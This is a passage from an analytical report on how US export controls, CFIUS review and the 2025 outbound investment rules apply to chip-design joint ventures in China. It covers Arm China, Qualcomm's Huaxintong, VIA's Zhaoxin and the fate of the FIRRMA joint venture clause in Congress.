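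This reading fits what Arm did next. It offered Chinese customers other cores that stayed below the limits, which it called "a compelling solution", and reported that losing sales of its fastest core had not materially affected its business. AMD had also stayed within the rules by supplying a slower design. In both cases the limit reduced the speed of each core but did not stop the transfer of a modern server design. A data center can make up for some of the lost performance by using more cores.

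Britain has since extended investment review to IP licenses, which the American CFIUS rules exclude through a worked example. Under the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, ministers can review purchases of assets, including IP, as well as companies. That July the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company. The Act does not cover Arm's 2018 deal because it applies only to transactions completed since November 2020.

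### Arm China in 2026

Arm China is still one of Arm's five largest customers, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Those five, which now include SoftBank, supplied 57 percent of Arm's $4.92 billion revenue in the year to March 2026. China's share of revenue has fallen. Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)* puts Arm's Chinese revenue at $749 million in the year to March 2025, or about 19 percent of that year's total.

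The controls still apply. In 2023, Arm described them as covering technology with potential military uses. In 2026, it added advanced computing, AI and advanced chipmaking, and mentioned restrictions on countries that the US government suspects of supplying China. Arm still licenses slower cores to Chinese customers and reports no material loss.

The main change is that Arm has begun selling chips. In March 2026 it introduced the AGI CPU, a server processor that it designed and other companies manufacture. On September 8 it announced that the computer maker Lenovo and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, would deploy the chip in China. Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户 智能体时代CPU格局如何变化？* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine was already using it to offer a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Arm would not give a timetable or the terms.

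Export controls could treat these sales very differently from the joint venture, because the control list covers chips and design technology separately. Arm may be able to sell China a finished processor containing cores whose designs it could not license there. The buyer gets the computing power but none of the design files, and Arm's engineers don't have to explain how the core works. It is unclear whether Arm China earns anything from the new chip, since its exclusive rights cover licensing IP.

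### Qualcomm's server chip in Guizhou

Qualcomm's venture most resembled AMD's at the start. Like AMD, Qualcomm was an American company that licensed its own server technology to a new Chinese firm and provided engineering help, and it did so in the same winter. It also had reason to want good relations with Beijing, having paid a $975 million antitrust fine in China in 2015.

The venture, Guizhou Huaxintong Semiconductor Technology, began with 1.85 billion yuan (about $280 million) of capital. An investment company owned by Guizhou province held 55 percent and Qualcomm held 45 percent. By August 2018, according to press reports, the partners had invested about $570 million, nearly twice AMD's license fee.

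Huaxintong's only product was the StarDragon 4800, a 48-core server processor launched in November 2018. It was a version of Qualcomm's Centriq 2400, which Qualcomm had begun selling a year earlier. Qualcomm's engineers in the United States had designed the core, which ran Arm instructions under an architecture license from Arm. The core's unpublished design files were therefore subject to the EAR, as AMD's were. CFIUS had no more power over Huaxintong, a new Chinese company, than over HMC. Qualcomm has not published how it classified the technology or whether it needed an export license.

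By the time the StarDragon went on sale, Qualcomm had largely given up on servers. It cut most of its server-chip team in 2018, while shareholders were pressing it to reduce costs. Qualcomm had designed Huaxintong's first product but was not going to supply a successor. In April 2019 staff learned that the venture would close at the end of the month.

The US government did not cause Huaxintong's closure. The company was not on the Entity List, and it closed two months before Commerce listed AMD's partners. Its commercial position was much weaker than Hygon's. Most server software in 2018 was written for x86, so a buyer of the StarDragon had to adapt or replace programs that would run unchanged on a Hygon chip. Hygon also had a shareholder, Sugon, that built servers and bought its processors. Even so, Hygon lost money until 2020, and it might have failed too if its owners had withdrawn their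 support in 2019.

Huaxintong's engineers kept their knowledge after the company closed. They had spent three years bringing a modern server processor from design to production, and they could take that experience to other Chinese firms. It is hard to trace how much of it those firms used, because engineers who change jobs leave no record comparable to Hygon's product line.

### VIA, Zhaoxin and another source of x86

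Taiwan's VIA is the third company with rights to make x86 processors, far behind Intel and AMD in sales. It entered the business in 1999 by buying two struggling American designers, Cyrix and Centaur Technology. Centaur stayed in Austin and designed VIA's later cores. The technology that reached Shanghai through VIA was therefore largely American, and any unpublished design files sent from Texas were subject to the EAR.

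The first chips from Shanghai-based Zhaoxin, released in 2014, were close copies of VIA's. In 2017 Zhaoxin released a processor with a substantially redesigned core, built-in graphics and Chinese encryption. In 2020 VIA agreed to sell Zhaoxin some of its processor and chipset technology for about $257 million, reportedly without the patents. A year later Intel paid VIA $125 million to hire many of the engineers at Centaur, VIA's American processor team.

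The legal basis for Zhaoxin's x86 chips is unclear. The usual explanation is that VIA's patent agreement with Intel covers VIA's subsidiaries, but VIA held only 14.75 percent of Zhaoxin in 2021, and a stake that small would not normally make Zhaoxin a subsidiary. An antitrust settlement between Intel and the US Federal Trade Commission in 2010 may be part of the explanation. It required Intel to offer VIA five more years of x86 rights, to 2018, and to change its patent agreements with VIA, AMD and Nvidia to give them more freedom to form joint ventures. Many of the older x86 patents have since expired.

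The settlement also makes it a little less certain that AMD took 51 percent of HMC because of its patent agreement with Intel. VIA's much smaller stake in its own joint venture shows that a majority was not always necessary, although VIA's terms may have differed from AMD's.

Zhaoxin's products have improved slowly. It planned to release its KX-7000 desktop processor in 2021 but did not release it until December 2023. The chip was about twice as fast as its predecessor and roughly level with Intel and AMD processors from the second half of the 2010s. In 2025 Zhaoxin introduced the KH-50000, a server processor with 96 cores, and in January 2026 announced that it was developing the KX-8000 for desktops.

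Zhaoxin is much smaller than Hygon. When it applied in 2025 to sell shares in Shanghai, it reported 2024 revenue of about 890 million yuan, a tenth of Hygon's, and a loss of about 950 million. The quality of the original design probably explains much of the gap. Hygon started with a core that AMD was about to sell against Intel's best, while Zhaoxin started with one meant for cheap, low-power computers. Access to x86 software cannot explain the gap, because both companies sell x86 processors, mainly to Chinese buyers who want a domestic supplier.

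### What differed from AMD's deal

| | Arm China | Huaxintong | Zhaoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign partner and stake | Arm, 49 percent in 2018; SoftBank, about 48 percent in 2023 | Qualcomm, 45 percent | VIA, 14.75 percent in 2021 |
| Who could direct it | The board in principle, Wu in practice from 2020 to 2022 | The provincial investor, with 55 percent | The Shanghai city government |
| Origin of the technology | Britain and the United States | United States | Mostly VIA's team in Texas |
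| Know-how transferred | Enough to license and support Arm's cores, with a ban on designing its own | Help in turning Qualcomm's design into a product | Enough to redesign the core within about four years |
| Outcome | Arm's main route into China | Closed in April 2019 | In business, but making losses in 2024 |

The Chinese engineers' learning depended more on the IP license and continued funding than on the foreign partner's stake, which had little effect. They learned more when the license let them change the design and the owners paid for them to keep doing so over several generations. Hygon and Zhaoxin had both the permission and the funding, while Arm China lacked the permission and Huaxintong lost support after one chip. Arm kept nearly half of its venture and allowed the least design work, whereas VIA kept the smallest stake of the foreign partners and its venture, Zhaoxin, learned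 enough to redesign its processor.

All these firms could license modern or fairly modern processor designs without a CFIUS review, whether or not they used a two-company structure like AMD's. Export controls affected how fast the designs AMD and Arm offered could be, but did not stop either from licensing server cores.

Hygon's commercial success was less typical. No other venture combined a strong first design, compatibility with x86 software and a large customer among its shareholders. BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019 and did not list Zhaoxin with it, yet Hygon grew much faster. Hygon might have grown faster still with AMD's help and easier access to foreign factories, but losing that access held it back less than a weak starting design held back Zhaoxin.

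### RISC-V, where there is nothing to license

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing the RISC-V instruction set in 2010 and published it for anyone to use. A Chinese company can therefore build a RISC-V processor without an IP license, a foreign partner or a fee. BIS cannot block the export of the instruction set under the EAR, which does not cover published information.

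A company still has to design a fast core, and it can keep that design secret or sell it, but some Chinese organizations have published theirs. Alibaba released several cores in 2021, as did the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These cores were slower than the best from Arm or AMD, but foreign governments cannot withdraw them.

In October 2023 several members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V with China. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China was using RISC-V to escape its dependence on American chip IP. One proposal was to require Americans to get an export license before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and its authority to act.

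Supporters of a restriction reasonably argue that experienced American engineers who help a Chinese team design a fast core give it much more than the published manual. But the EAR already cover unpublished advice of this kind if it involves listed technology, and BIS enforces that part of the list. In 2022, 3E002 accounted for 35 percent of the technology export licenses BIS approved for foreign staff in the United States, according to Reinsch and Junusova's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study published in October 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

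A wider ban would mostly extend restrictions to work on the shared standard and on openly published designs. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, opposed restrictions, comparing RISC-V with other open standards used across the industry. It had moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about political interference. If American engineers had to withdraw, their Chinese colleagues could keep using everything already published and would have more influence over the next version. American companies would also lose a cheaper alternative to Arm. Qualcomm, which was fighting Arm in court over its IP license, joined four European companies in 2023 to form a venture promoting RISC-V, and Arm warned investors about the venture in its prospectus.

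### Do controls push Chinese firms to replace American designs?

Reinsch and Junusova argue that export controls encourage Chinese firms to replace American design tools and IP, and so weaken the American lead that the controls are meant to protect. Their main example in IP is HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, which they say is working to replace Arm's technology with RISC-V designs. They count Arm among the American technologies that Huawei wants to avoid, although Arm is British. The distinction may hardly matter to Huawei, since American rules can cover Arm's products too.

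Most of the study's evidence concerns electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out and check a chip. The dominant firms are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based subsidiary of a German group. Their share of the Chinese market fell from about 90 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Chinese firms also keep using software they already have, according to the study. HiSilicon bought ten-year licenses for tools that can design 7-nanometer chips, and after the US restrictions it lost updates and technical support but kept the programs. Hygon was in a similar position with AMD's designs.

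The timing makes the controls look less decisive. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 11.5 percent in 2020, and then only to 12.5 percent in 2022. The fastest growth came before August 2022, when BIS first restricted software for designing the most advanced chips. Huawei's addition to the Entity List in 2019 may have contributed, but Beijing had been funding design software since the 1990s. Arm also told investors that Chinese customers might develop their own technology for both reasons, because they feared American or British restrictions and because of the Chinese government's industrial policy.

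Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which make chip-manufacturing equipment, funded the study with SEMI's ESD Alliance, which represents the design-software industry. All three have an interest in the conclusion that controls backfire, though that doesn't make it wrong. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches a similar conclusion about finished chips, where Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers since 2022, most visibly for older types.

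Despite the push to replace foreign tools, experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova think China is at least a decade from producing leading design software. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, had 6 percent of the Chinese market in 2024, and its tools could not cover the whole design process. Reinsch and Junusova rate the shortage of engineers in the United States and weak enforcement as larger threats to American economic security than Chinese substitution.

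In their account of enforcement, they also write that some foreign design-software firms and Chinese chip companies formed joint ventures with third parties, which then passed American tools to Chinese engineers and hid the original sale. They report that some ventures between American software suppliers and Chinese firms looked like a way to keep supplying restricted customers while being able to deny it. They do not name any of these ventures, so the claims are hard to check. If the claims are right, these ventures differ from those of AMD, Arm, Qualcomm and VIA, which the partners announced publicly and did not depend on concealing the customer.

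## The joint venture clause Congress removed in 2018

CFIUS could not review ventures like these in 2016 because the foreign partner gained no control of a US business. On November 8, 2017, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) to change that. Congress removed the clause on joint ventures before passing the bill in August 2018. Congress instead told the Commerce Department to identify important technologies and put them under export controls. Commerce used this mandate for some new technologies, but not for the older chip know-how that had worried the bill's drafters.

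### What the clause covered

The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), would have let CFIUS review any deal in which an American "critical technology company" gave a foreign person "both intellectual property and associated support". This covered joint ventures and every other arrangement except "an ordinary customer relationship".

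A company met the first condition if it designed, made or traded in at least one critical technology. Critical technologies included everything on the Commerce Control List that the United States restricted under international agreements, and CFIUS could add others that might be essential to national security. The condition applied to the company, not its contribution, so a firm with one controlled product could need a review for sharing an uncontrolled one. Hanke later described the clause more narrowly, as covering only IP and know-how related to critical technology. The bill as introduced had no such limit, but it required CFIUS to define the covered contributions further by regulation, so CFIUS could have added one.

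The word "both" excluded many deals. A company that only licensed its patents would not have needed a review, and neither would one that lent engineers without licensing any IP. Cornyn said he was leaving transfers of "basically, just the IP" to export controls and wanted CFIUS to review deals that also included know-how, which he called the "secret sauce". It is less clear whether a company would have needed a review if it handed over complete design files but answered no questions about them. *Notable Provisions in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)*, a summary from the time, pointed out that the bill left the meaning of "associated support" to future regulations.

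The bill did not define an ordinary customer relationship either. Selling servers with telephone support would presumably have counted as one. The exception is harder to apply to a company like Arm, whose ordinary customers are the chipmakers that license its designs.

CFIUS could also have exempted partners from friendly countries, using criteria such as a mutual defense treaty, and contributions whose risks other laws already dealt with adequately.

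### Would it have caught the AMD deal?

If the clause had been law in February 2016, it would very probably have covered AMD's deal with THATIC. AMD was a critical technology company because it had encryption technology on the control list. It licensed IP to the ventures and promised them engineering support. Its partners were more than ordinary customers, because AMD owned shares in both ventures and was to receive part of the design company's profits.

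CFIUS treats a company as foreign if a foreign party can control it, and a veto is sometimes enough for control. AMD owned 51 percent of HMC and might have argued that HMC was not a foreign person, but it had told its investors that it could not direct HMC alone.

The narrower version that Hanke described could have allowed the deal. AMD had left out encryption and apparently kept the core within the control list's other limits, so it could have said that nothing it contributed was critical technology. CFIUS itself would then have had to designate processor design as critical.

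If CFIUS had had jurisdiction, the Treasury could not have rejected the Pentagon's objections as it did in 2016. CFIUS could have asked who at HMC could open the source code, set conditions on access, or recommended that the President block the deal. It could also have approved the deal unchanged, particularly if Commerce had repeated its view that the technology was unrestricted.

The bill would have done little about the deal AMD had already made. It would have applied to transactions proposed, pending or completed on or after the day it became law. CFIUS might have argued that AMD's contribution was still pending in 2018, since its engineers were still helping the ventures. But the new powers were to take effect only once CFIUS had enough staff, and the ones Congress did pass took full effect in February 2020. By then the Entity List had stopped AMD from helping the ventures.

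Of the other ventures, Qualcomm's fits the clause best because an American company supplied both a processor design and the engineers to develop it. VIA is Taiwanese, but its design team in Texas might have counted as a US critical technology company. AMD's sale of its packaging plants is a harder case because AMD licensed its technology to the buyers' new companies, but the plants' staff already had most of the know-how.

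### An acquisition by another route

Cornyn's main argument was that CFIUS should review any deal with the same security consequences as buying an American company. In a Senate speech reported in Bloomberg's *Top Senate Republican Cornyn Slams Tech Lobby's CFIUS Bill Push*, he called joint ventures "essentially acquisitions by another name". If CFIUS would stop a Chinese firm from buying a chip company, he saw no reason to let the firm get the company's capability through a joint venture. He also argued that American companies did not enter these ventures freely, because China often demanded technology in return for access to its market.

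The Treasury supported the clause. Assistant Secretary Heath Tarbert told the Senate Banking Committee on January 25, 2018 that some companies were moving critical technology and the expertise behind it into offshore joint ventures, but he gave no examples (*Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert Assistant Secretary of the Treasury*). He described CFIUS as a backstop that would act only where existing law could not deal with the risk. The Treasury had agreed with AMD in 2016 that such ventures were outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, so this was a change of position, although the Treasury had been interpreting the old law then and was now asking for a new one.

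Cornyn thought export controls were inadequate partly because they often depend on whether the customer is civilian or military. He said that in China, where the government deliberately combines the two industries, diversion to the military was "a foregone conclusion". That was too strong a claim to make about every American product, but the AMD deal gives it some support, since Sugon had acknowledged military users. The risk did not by itself justify CFIUS review, however, because Commerce could have responded by requiring more export licenses for China and refusing more applications.

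James Mulvenon, whose company analyzed Chinese technology for US agencies, gave a more specific example at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on January 18, 2018, published as *CFIUS Reform* (2019). In his example, a company removes the 30 percent of a technology that export controls cover and transfers the rest to a venture in China. Its engineers still know how the missing part works, and when the venture runs into a problem, they help to put it back. AMD had done something like the first step when it weakened its processor for HMC, but there is no evidence that its engineers ever helped to restore what was removed.

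Mulvenon had said that export controls did not cover what such an engineer passed on. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, pointed out that the engineer would need an export license to explain controlled technology. Mulvenon accepted this and said the real problem was enforcement, because nobody outside the venture would hear the conversation. CFIUS could have reviewed the venture before the engineers met.

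The supporters had a better argument about technology that needed no export license. Van Hollen's correction does not apply to such technology, because an engineer may legally explain it to anyone who is not otherwise restricted. The drafters worried most about older chip know-how, which needed no license.

### IBM's case for relying on export controls

The best-known opponent of the joint venture clause was Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs. He had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush and had represented the department on CFIUS. He supported most of the bill, including new powers over minority investments and land near military bases. The law firm Steptoe reported in early 2018 that most critics of CFIUS's proposed new powers had also concentrated on the joint venture clause.

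Padilla (2018) argued in *Statement of Christopher Padilla* that CFIUS would become a second export control agency. The National Law Review's *Proposed CFIUS Law Will Impose New Export Controls on US Businesses* described how this might work. The Commerce Department is a member of CFIUS and does many of its technical reviews, so the same officials could examine a single transfer twice.

The bill's supporters replied that CFIUS could exempt anything that export controls already handled. A CFIUS review also wouldn't duplicate Commerce's work when a company doesn't need an export license, because nobody at Commerce has reviewed the transfer. Padilla complained that most of the deals the clause would cover involved technology the government had already decided not to control, which he thought made a review pointless. Cornyn thought these deals should be reviewed because Commerce decided what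 to control by looking at a technology in general, while CFIUS would look at a particular Chinese partner and what it could learn.

### Routine business and an overloaded committee

Padilla feared that the clause would cover ordinary sales. His examples included a server sold with technical support to a bank in Singapore, a database licensed to a drug company in Switzerland, and trademark licenses. He predicted that CFIUS's caseload would rise from about 250 a year to thousands or even tens of thousands.

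The trademark example is weak, because a trademark license without technical help would not have met the requirement for both IP and support. The other two look like ordinary customer relationships, but Padilla was right that the bill did not define that exception, and companies would have had to wait for CFIUS to do so. His choice of Singapore and Switzerland also helped his argument, because neither has a mutual defense treaty with the United States. Neither would have had an obvious claim to the exemption for allies, though CFIUS could have used other criteria.

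CFIUS was already under strain. Tarbert told the committee that CFIUS had handled almost 240 cases in 2017, up from fewer than 100 in 2010, and that about 70 percent of those had gone to a full investigation, compared with 4 percent in 2007. Padilla guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on CFIUS across all the agencies.

Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told the Senate committee that the wider role would cost about $100 million a year. Cornyn said the price of one B-21 bomber, which the Air Force expected to be more than $500 million, would pay for several years of it. The two men roughly agreed on the cost of reviewing these deals, but not on whether the reviews were worth it.

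Hufbauer suggested that CFIUS reduce the number of cases by naming the hostile countries and critical technologies that concerned it. This would have left out Padilla's customers in Singapore and Switzerland while still covering AMD's partners. Hanke says that early drafts listed higher-risk countries but that the administration rejected the idea, even though many companies and House members supported it.

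### Losing sales to foreign rivals

IBM also argued that a purely American restriction would help foreign competitors. Padilla said that three quarters of the world's research spending in 2017 took place outside the United States, so a Chinese customer turned away by an American firm could often go elsewhere. He added that companies might move research abroad to avoid CFIUS. IBM already had laboratories in Switzerland and Brazil.

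The strength of this argument depends on the technology. It was fairly weak for AMD's deal, because the only foreign company with rights to make x86 processors was VIA, and its cores were much slower. It was stronger for Qualcomm's deal, since a Chinese firm could license server cores from Arm in Britain. Hufbauer wanted CFIUS to consider foreign suppliers in each case, and he wanted the government to press allies to block the same sale. Pressing allies would have helped only if they agreed, and in 2018 few had laws that let them review such deals.

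Padilla thought the lists of controlled technology were badly out of date, and said the Defense Department had stopped updating its own list of militarily critical technologies in 2011. He proposed using a power Commerce had held since 2012 to control a new technology immediately for a year while it sought agreement from other countries. In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee, he reported that Commerce had used this power for four categories of items, and had issued eight export licenses for such items in 2015. These figures support his claim that Commerce had the power to act, but also suggest that it rarely used it.

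### The companies' own interests

Robert Pittenger, the North Carolina Republican who introduced the House version of the bill, accused its opponents of protecting their own business in China. In *How China Pushes the Limits on Military Technology Transfer* (Pittenger, 2018), he named General Electric and IBM as the companies working hardest against the bill. Karan Bhatia of General Electric and Padilla replied in letters to the Wall Street Journal. In *Tech Export Review Is Completely Inadequate* (Pittenger, 2018), he answered that he had never called their ventures illegal, and that the problem was that current law allowed them.

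IBM had a direct interest in the clause. In 2014 it had licensed its Power server processors to a Chinese company, an arrangement somewhat similar to AMD's. Bloomberg reported that IBM spent more than $5.3 million on lobbying in 2017, including on CFIUS. Padilla told Senator Tom Cotton in writing that no Chinese entity had pressed IBM to oppose the bill or hand over technology. He also said that most of IBM's business in China needed no individual export license.

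In the same answers, Padilla said US export controls had long kept technology transfers to China several generations behind the best products sold elsewhere. The AMD deal is a clear exception. AMD licensed the Zen core to HMC in 2016, before it had sold any Zen chips, and the Chinese version reached the market about a year after AMD's own. Removing encryption and slowing some calculations made the Chinese chip worse, but did not put it several generations behind.

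### How the clause came out

The clause began to lose support in the House. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, and Ed Royce, who chaired Foreign Affairs, were sceptical of it, according to Bloomberg. Royce's committee was also working on a new export control bill, which gave opponents of the clause an alternative to vote for. Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018) reports that members discussed this bill together with the one containing the clause at a hearing on March 14. Wolf (2018), who had run export controls at Commerce under President Obama, told a House committee in April that the government could address the same concerns by using existing controls more creatively.

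An early alternative would still have involved reviewing deals. Bloomberg described a possible amendment under which Commerce would review overseas joint ventures, with advice from the State and Defense Departments. Tarbert indicated that the Treasury could accept another process if the intelligence agencies had a role in it. Congress settled on a weaker alternative, in which no agency would review ventures as such. Commerce would decide which technologies to control, and a venture would need the government's permission only if it used one of them.

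The Senate Banking Committee approved a rewritten bill on May 22 in which the compromise had replaced the clause. The Senate passed its version on June 18 as part of the annual defense bill. The House text of June 26, printed in the Congressional Record (2018), combined the CFIUS bill with the new export control law. House and Senate negotiators then moved the compromise from the CFIUS bill to the export control law, where it became section 1758.

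Hanke blames companies with large operations in China for the loss of the clause and for a second change during these negotiations. The Senate would have let CFIUS decide which additional technologies were critical. House negotiators gave that decision to Commerce, which Hanke says had been far less worried about technology going to China. CFIUS did gain power over some minority investments in American technology companies, but only if the companies worked with technology that other agencies had already put under control.

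### What section 1758 required

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act told Commerce to lead a regular search with other departments for "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security. Commerce then had to control their export, at a minimum by requiring licenses for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The United States would start alone and spend up to three years trying to persuade other countries to adopt the same control. This was an odd result for IBM, which had warned against acting alone, though the search for allies was close to what Padilla had proposed.

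According to Hanke, Congress meant "emerging" and "foundational" to cover different technologies. Emerging technologies were new, often from start-ups, and Commerce had not yet listed them for control. Foundational technologies were mature ones that Commerce had already released from control, but in which American companies still had valuable know-how. Congress intended the foundational category to address joint ventures in China, particularly in chips.

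Congress kept some of the old clause. If a joint venture applies for an export license for one of these technologies, Commerce may ask who owns the foreign partners. Commerce also does not have to require export licenses for finished products sold with the technical information that a company normally gives its customers. This exception addressed IBM's complaint about servers and databases more clearly than the original bill had.

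But the new approach was poorly suited to a deal like AMD's. CFIUS could have reviewed a single venture and considered whether the Chinese partner should get that particular processor core and that much help. Commerce would have had to define older processor know-how in technical terms and restrict every American company that shared it with China. Many of those companies would have been sharing it in ways that raised no concerns, and all of them could have objected during the public comment period.

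### What BIS did with the mandate

BIS, which handled the work for Commerce, began quickly and then slowed down. These are its main steps up to 2022.

| Date | What BIS did | Bearing on chip ventures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology | One was microprocessor technology |
| January 2020 | Controlled software for analyzing geographic images automatically | None |
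| August 2020 | Asked for comments on foundational technology | Suggested chipmaking equipment, among other items |
| October 2020 | Controlled six emerging technologies | Two were for manufacturing the most advanced chips |
| May 2022 | Stopped separating emerging from foundational technology | Ended the category meant for joint ventures |
| August 2022 | Controlled four more technologies | One was software for designing chips with a new type of transistor |

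Hanke counted 37 controls on emerging technologies by September 2021. Only the control on the image software was purely American. The United States had agreed on most of the others with other countries, usually through the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS had received several dozen comments on foundational technologies but had not controlled any of those technologies.

The August 2020 notice shows that BIS understood what Congress wanted. BIS suggested starting with lightly restricted items, such as those in the tier that includes the chip technology entry 3E991. A stricter rule for part of that entry could have covered the know-how in a processor venture, but BIS never issued one under the heading of foundational technologies.

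The Commerce Department did restrict a good deal of chip technology in other ways. The broad controls on advanced chips that began in October 2022 relied mainly on its general powers. In September 2024 it restricted the technology for designing and making chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel the current flows through. That rule covers know-how directly, so an American firm could need an export license to teach it to a Chinese partner. But these transistors are used in the newest chips, and Congress had created the foundational category for old ones.

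### Why BIS never used the foundational category

In his 2021 testimony, Hanke said the work on joint ventures "never got off the ground" under President Trump and seemed to be stalled under President Biden. He blamed the pace partly on BIS's preference for international agreement, since a new Wassenaar control can take two or three years. The delay also limited CFIUS, which Hanke thought had probably not reviewed any minority investments on the basis of a section 1758 control in the law's first three years. House Republicans had suggested in 2020 that Congress might give the job to another agency if BIS made no progress.

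According to Hanke, BIS intended to write narrow controls on particular items, as it did for the rest of the control list, and had made clear that it would not publish general lists of emerging and foundational technologies. Narrow controls make sense because if BIS listed "microprocessor technology" without technical limits, almost any email between an American chip designer and a Chinese colleague could need an export license. Padilla had made the same point about the original bill, saying that companies needed to know in advance what the government was worried about.

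BIS gave another explanation in May 2022, when it proposed controls on four marine toxins. It said that some technologies could fit either category and that sorting them had delayed its work, so it would now call them all "section 1758 technologies". The law applied the same controls to both groups, so the label didn't matter to exporters, but it had affected what BIS was supposed to look for. Without a separate foundational category, BIS could meet its mandate entirely with new technologies, which were easier to agree on with allies and which fewer companies were already selling.

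Hanke may underestimate how difficult the task was. Section 1758 required BIS to consider whether a technology was being developed in other countries and whether an American control would work. Older technology does badly on both tests, because foreign companies have had time to learn it. BIS could reasonably have concluded that a control on older server cores would send Chinese customers to Arm, at least for designs below the British limits. That conclusion would have been harder to defend for x86, where Chinese customers had no good non-American alternative to AMD and Intel.

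The result also weakens IBM's case. Padilla had told the Senate that Commerce could update its lists at once, without waiting for other countries, if Congress used its oversight powers to insist on it. Congress went further and required the updates by law, but BIS still mostly waited for other countries. Export controls could have covered the know-how in these ventures, as IBM said, but only if BIS had been willing to restrict technology it had already released.

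Hanke thought in 2021 that Commerce could still close the joint venture gap without a new law, and its power to do so does not expire. By then, Cornyn and Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had proposed another approach, a new committee led by the US Trade Representative that would screen American investments and the movement of critical production to countries such as China. Congress did not adopt their plan, but the idea of screening outbound investment led to the Treasury program that began in January 2025.

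## The outbound investment rules and what they leave out

President Biden created the Treasury program by executive order in August 2023, after several bills to screen outbound investment had failed in Congress. The Treasury published the detailed rule in November 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. An American chip firm must notify the Treasury if it forms a joint venture in China to design processors, but not if it licenses the same designs to the same partner without taking shares.

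The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) describes two tiers of investment under the program, those that are banned and those that need only a notice. The investor has to work out which tier applies. No official reviews the deal first, whereas CFIUS examines deals one by one.

### Who has to comply

The U.S. Treasury (2024) rule applies to "US persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but an American company that holds more than half of the subsidiary's votes must report its notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent banned ones. If AMD's votes match its shares, it would have these duties for HMC, where it has a majority, but not for the design company.

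AMD and Qualcomm are US persons, but Arm and VIA are not. VIA's design team in Texas would not have brought its deal under the program, because coverage depends on who enters the deal, whereas under the EAR it depends on where the technology comes from. An American executive at a foreign company may not direct a deal that the program would ban for a US person, but can comply by staying out of the decision.

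The other side of the deal must be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a Chinese person or company engaged in one of the rule's listed activities. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. Some companies elsewhere are also covered because a Chinese firm in which they hold a stake accounts for most of their revenue or spending.

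The test is simpler for joint ventures, because the Chinese partner becomes a covered foreign person by taking part in the venture. Qualcomm's partner in Guizhou, a provincial investment company, would have qualified even if it had never done any chip work.

### Which deals count

Six kinds of deal fall under the rule:

- buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares
- lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits, board seats or similar rights
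- converting such an interest into shares
- acquiring or developing operations in China that will carry out a listed activity
- entering a joint venture
- investing in a foreign fund that is likely to buy into Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies

The joint venture clause covers entering a joint venture, "wherever located", with a Chinese partner if the US firm knows that the venture will carry out, or plans to carry out, a listed activity. The clause applies regardless of what each partner contributes, so AMD's patents would have been enough. Unlike the CFIUS rules, it does not require one partner to contribute an American business.

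In *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024), the law firm Covington warned clients that the clauses on joint ventures and new operations effectively regulate what companies may do in China, although the Treasury presents the program as an investment rule.

### Which chip work the rule bans

| Activity in China | Banned | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
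| Designing chips | Chips that reach the limits in control-list entry 3A090.a, mainly AI chips, and chips that run near absolute zero | All other chips |
| Making chips | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below or with non-planar transistors, advanced memory, and some unusual materials | All other chips |
| Packaging chips | 2.5D and 3D packaging | All other packaging |
| Chip-design software | All | None |
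| Manufacturing equipment | Machines for volume production of chips or for advanced packaging | None |
| Supercomputers | At least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision in a limited space | None |

A venture that designs chips and orders them from a foundry does not "fabricate" them under the rule, which defines the term as forming transistors and other devices on a wafer. The U.S. Treasury explained in the preamble to *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) that a company normally has to perform a listed activity itself. A venture could therefore design a server processor for a 3-nanometer factory, and the investment would require only a notice as long as the chip stayed below the performance limit.

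Under the outbound investment rules, a joint venture with Tongfu for the flip-chip packaging that AMD's former plants did in 2016 would require a notice to the Treasury, and one for the 2.5D packaging that AI chips use would be illegal. If the rules had applied in 2016, the Treasury might have treated AMD's deal as entering a joint venture with Tongfu, even though AMD was selling shares in the plants.

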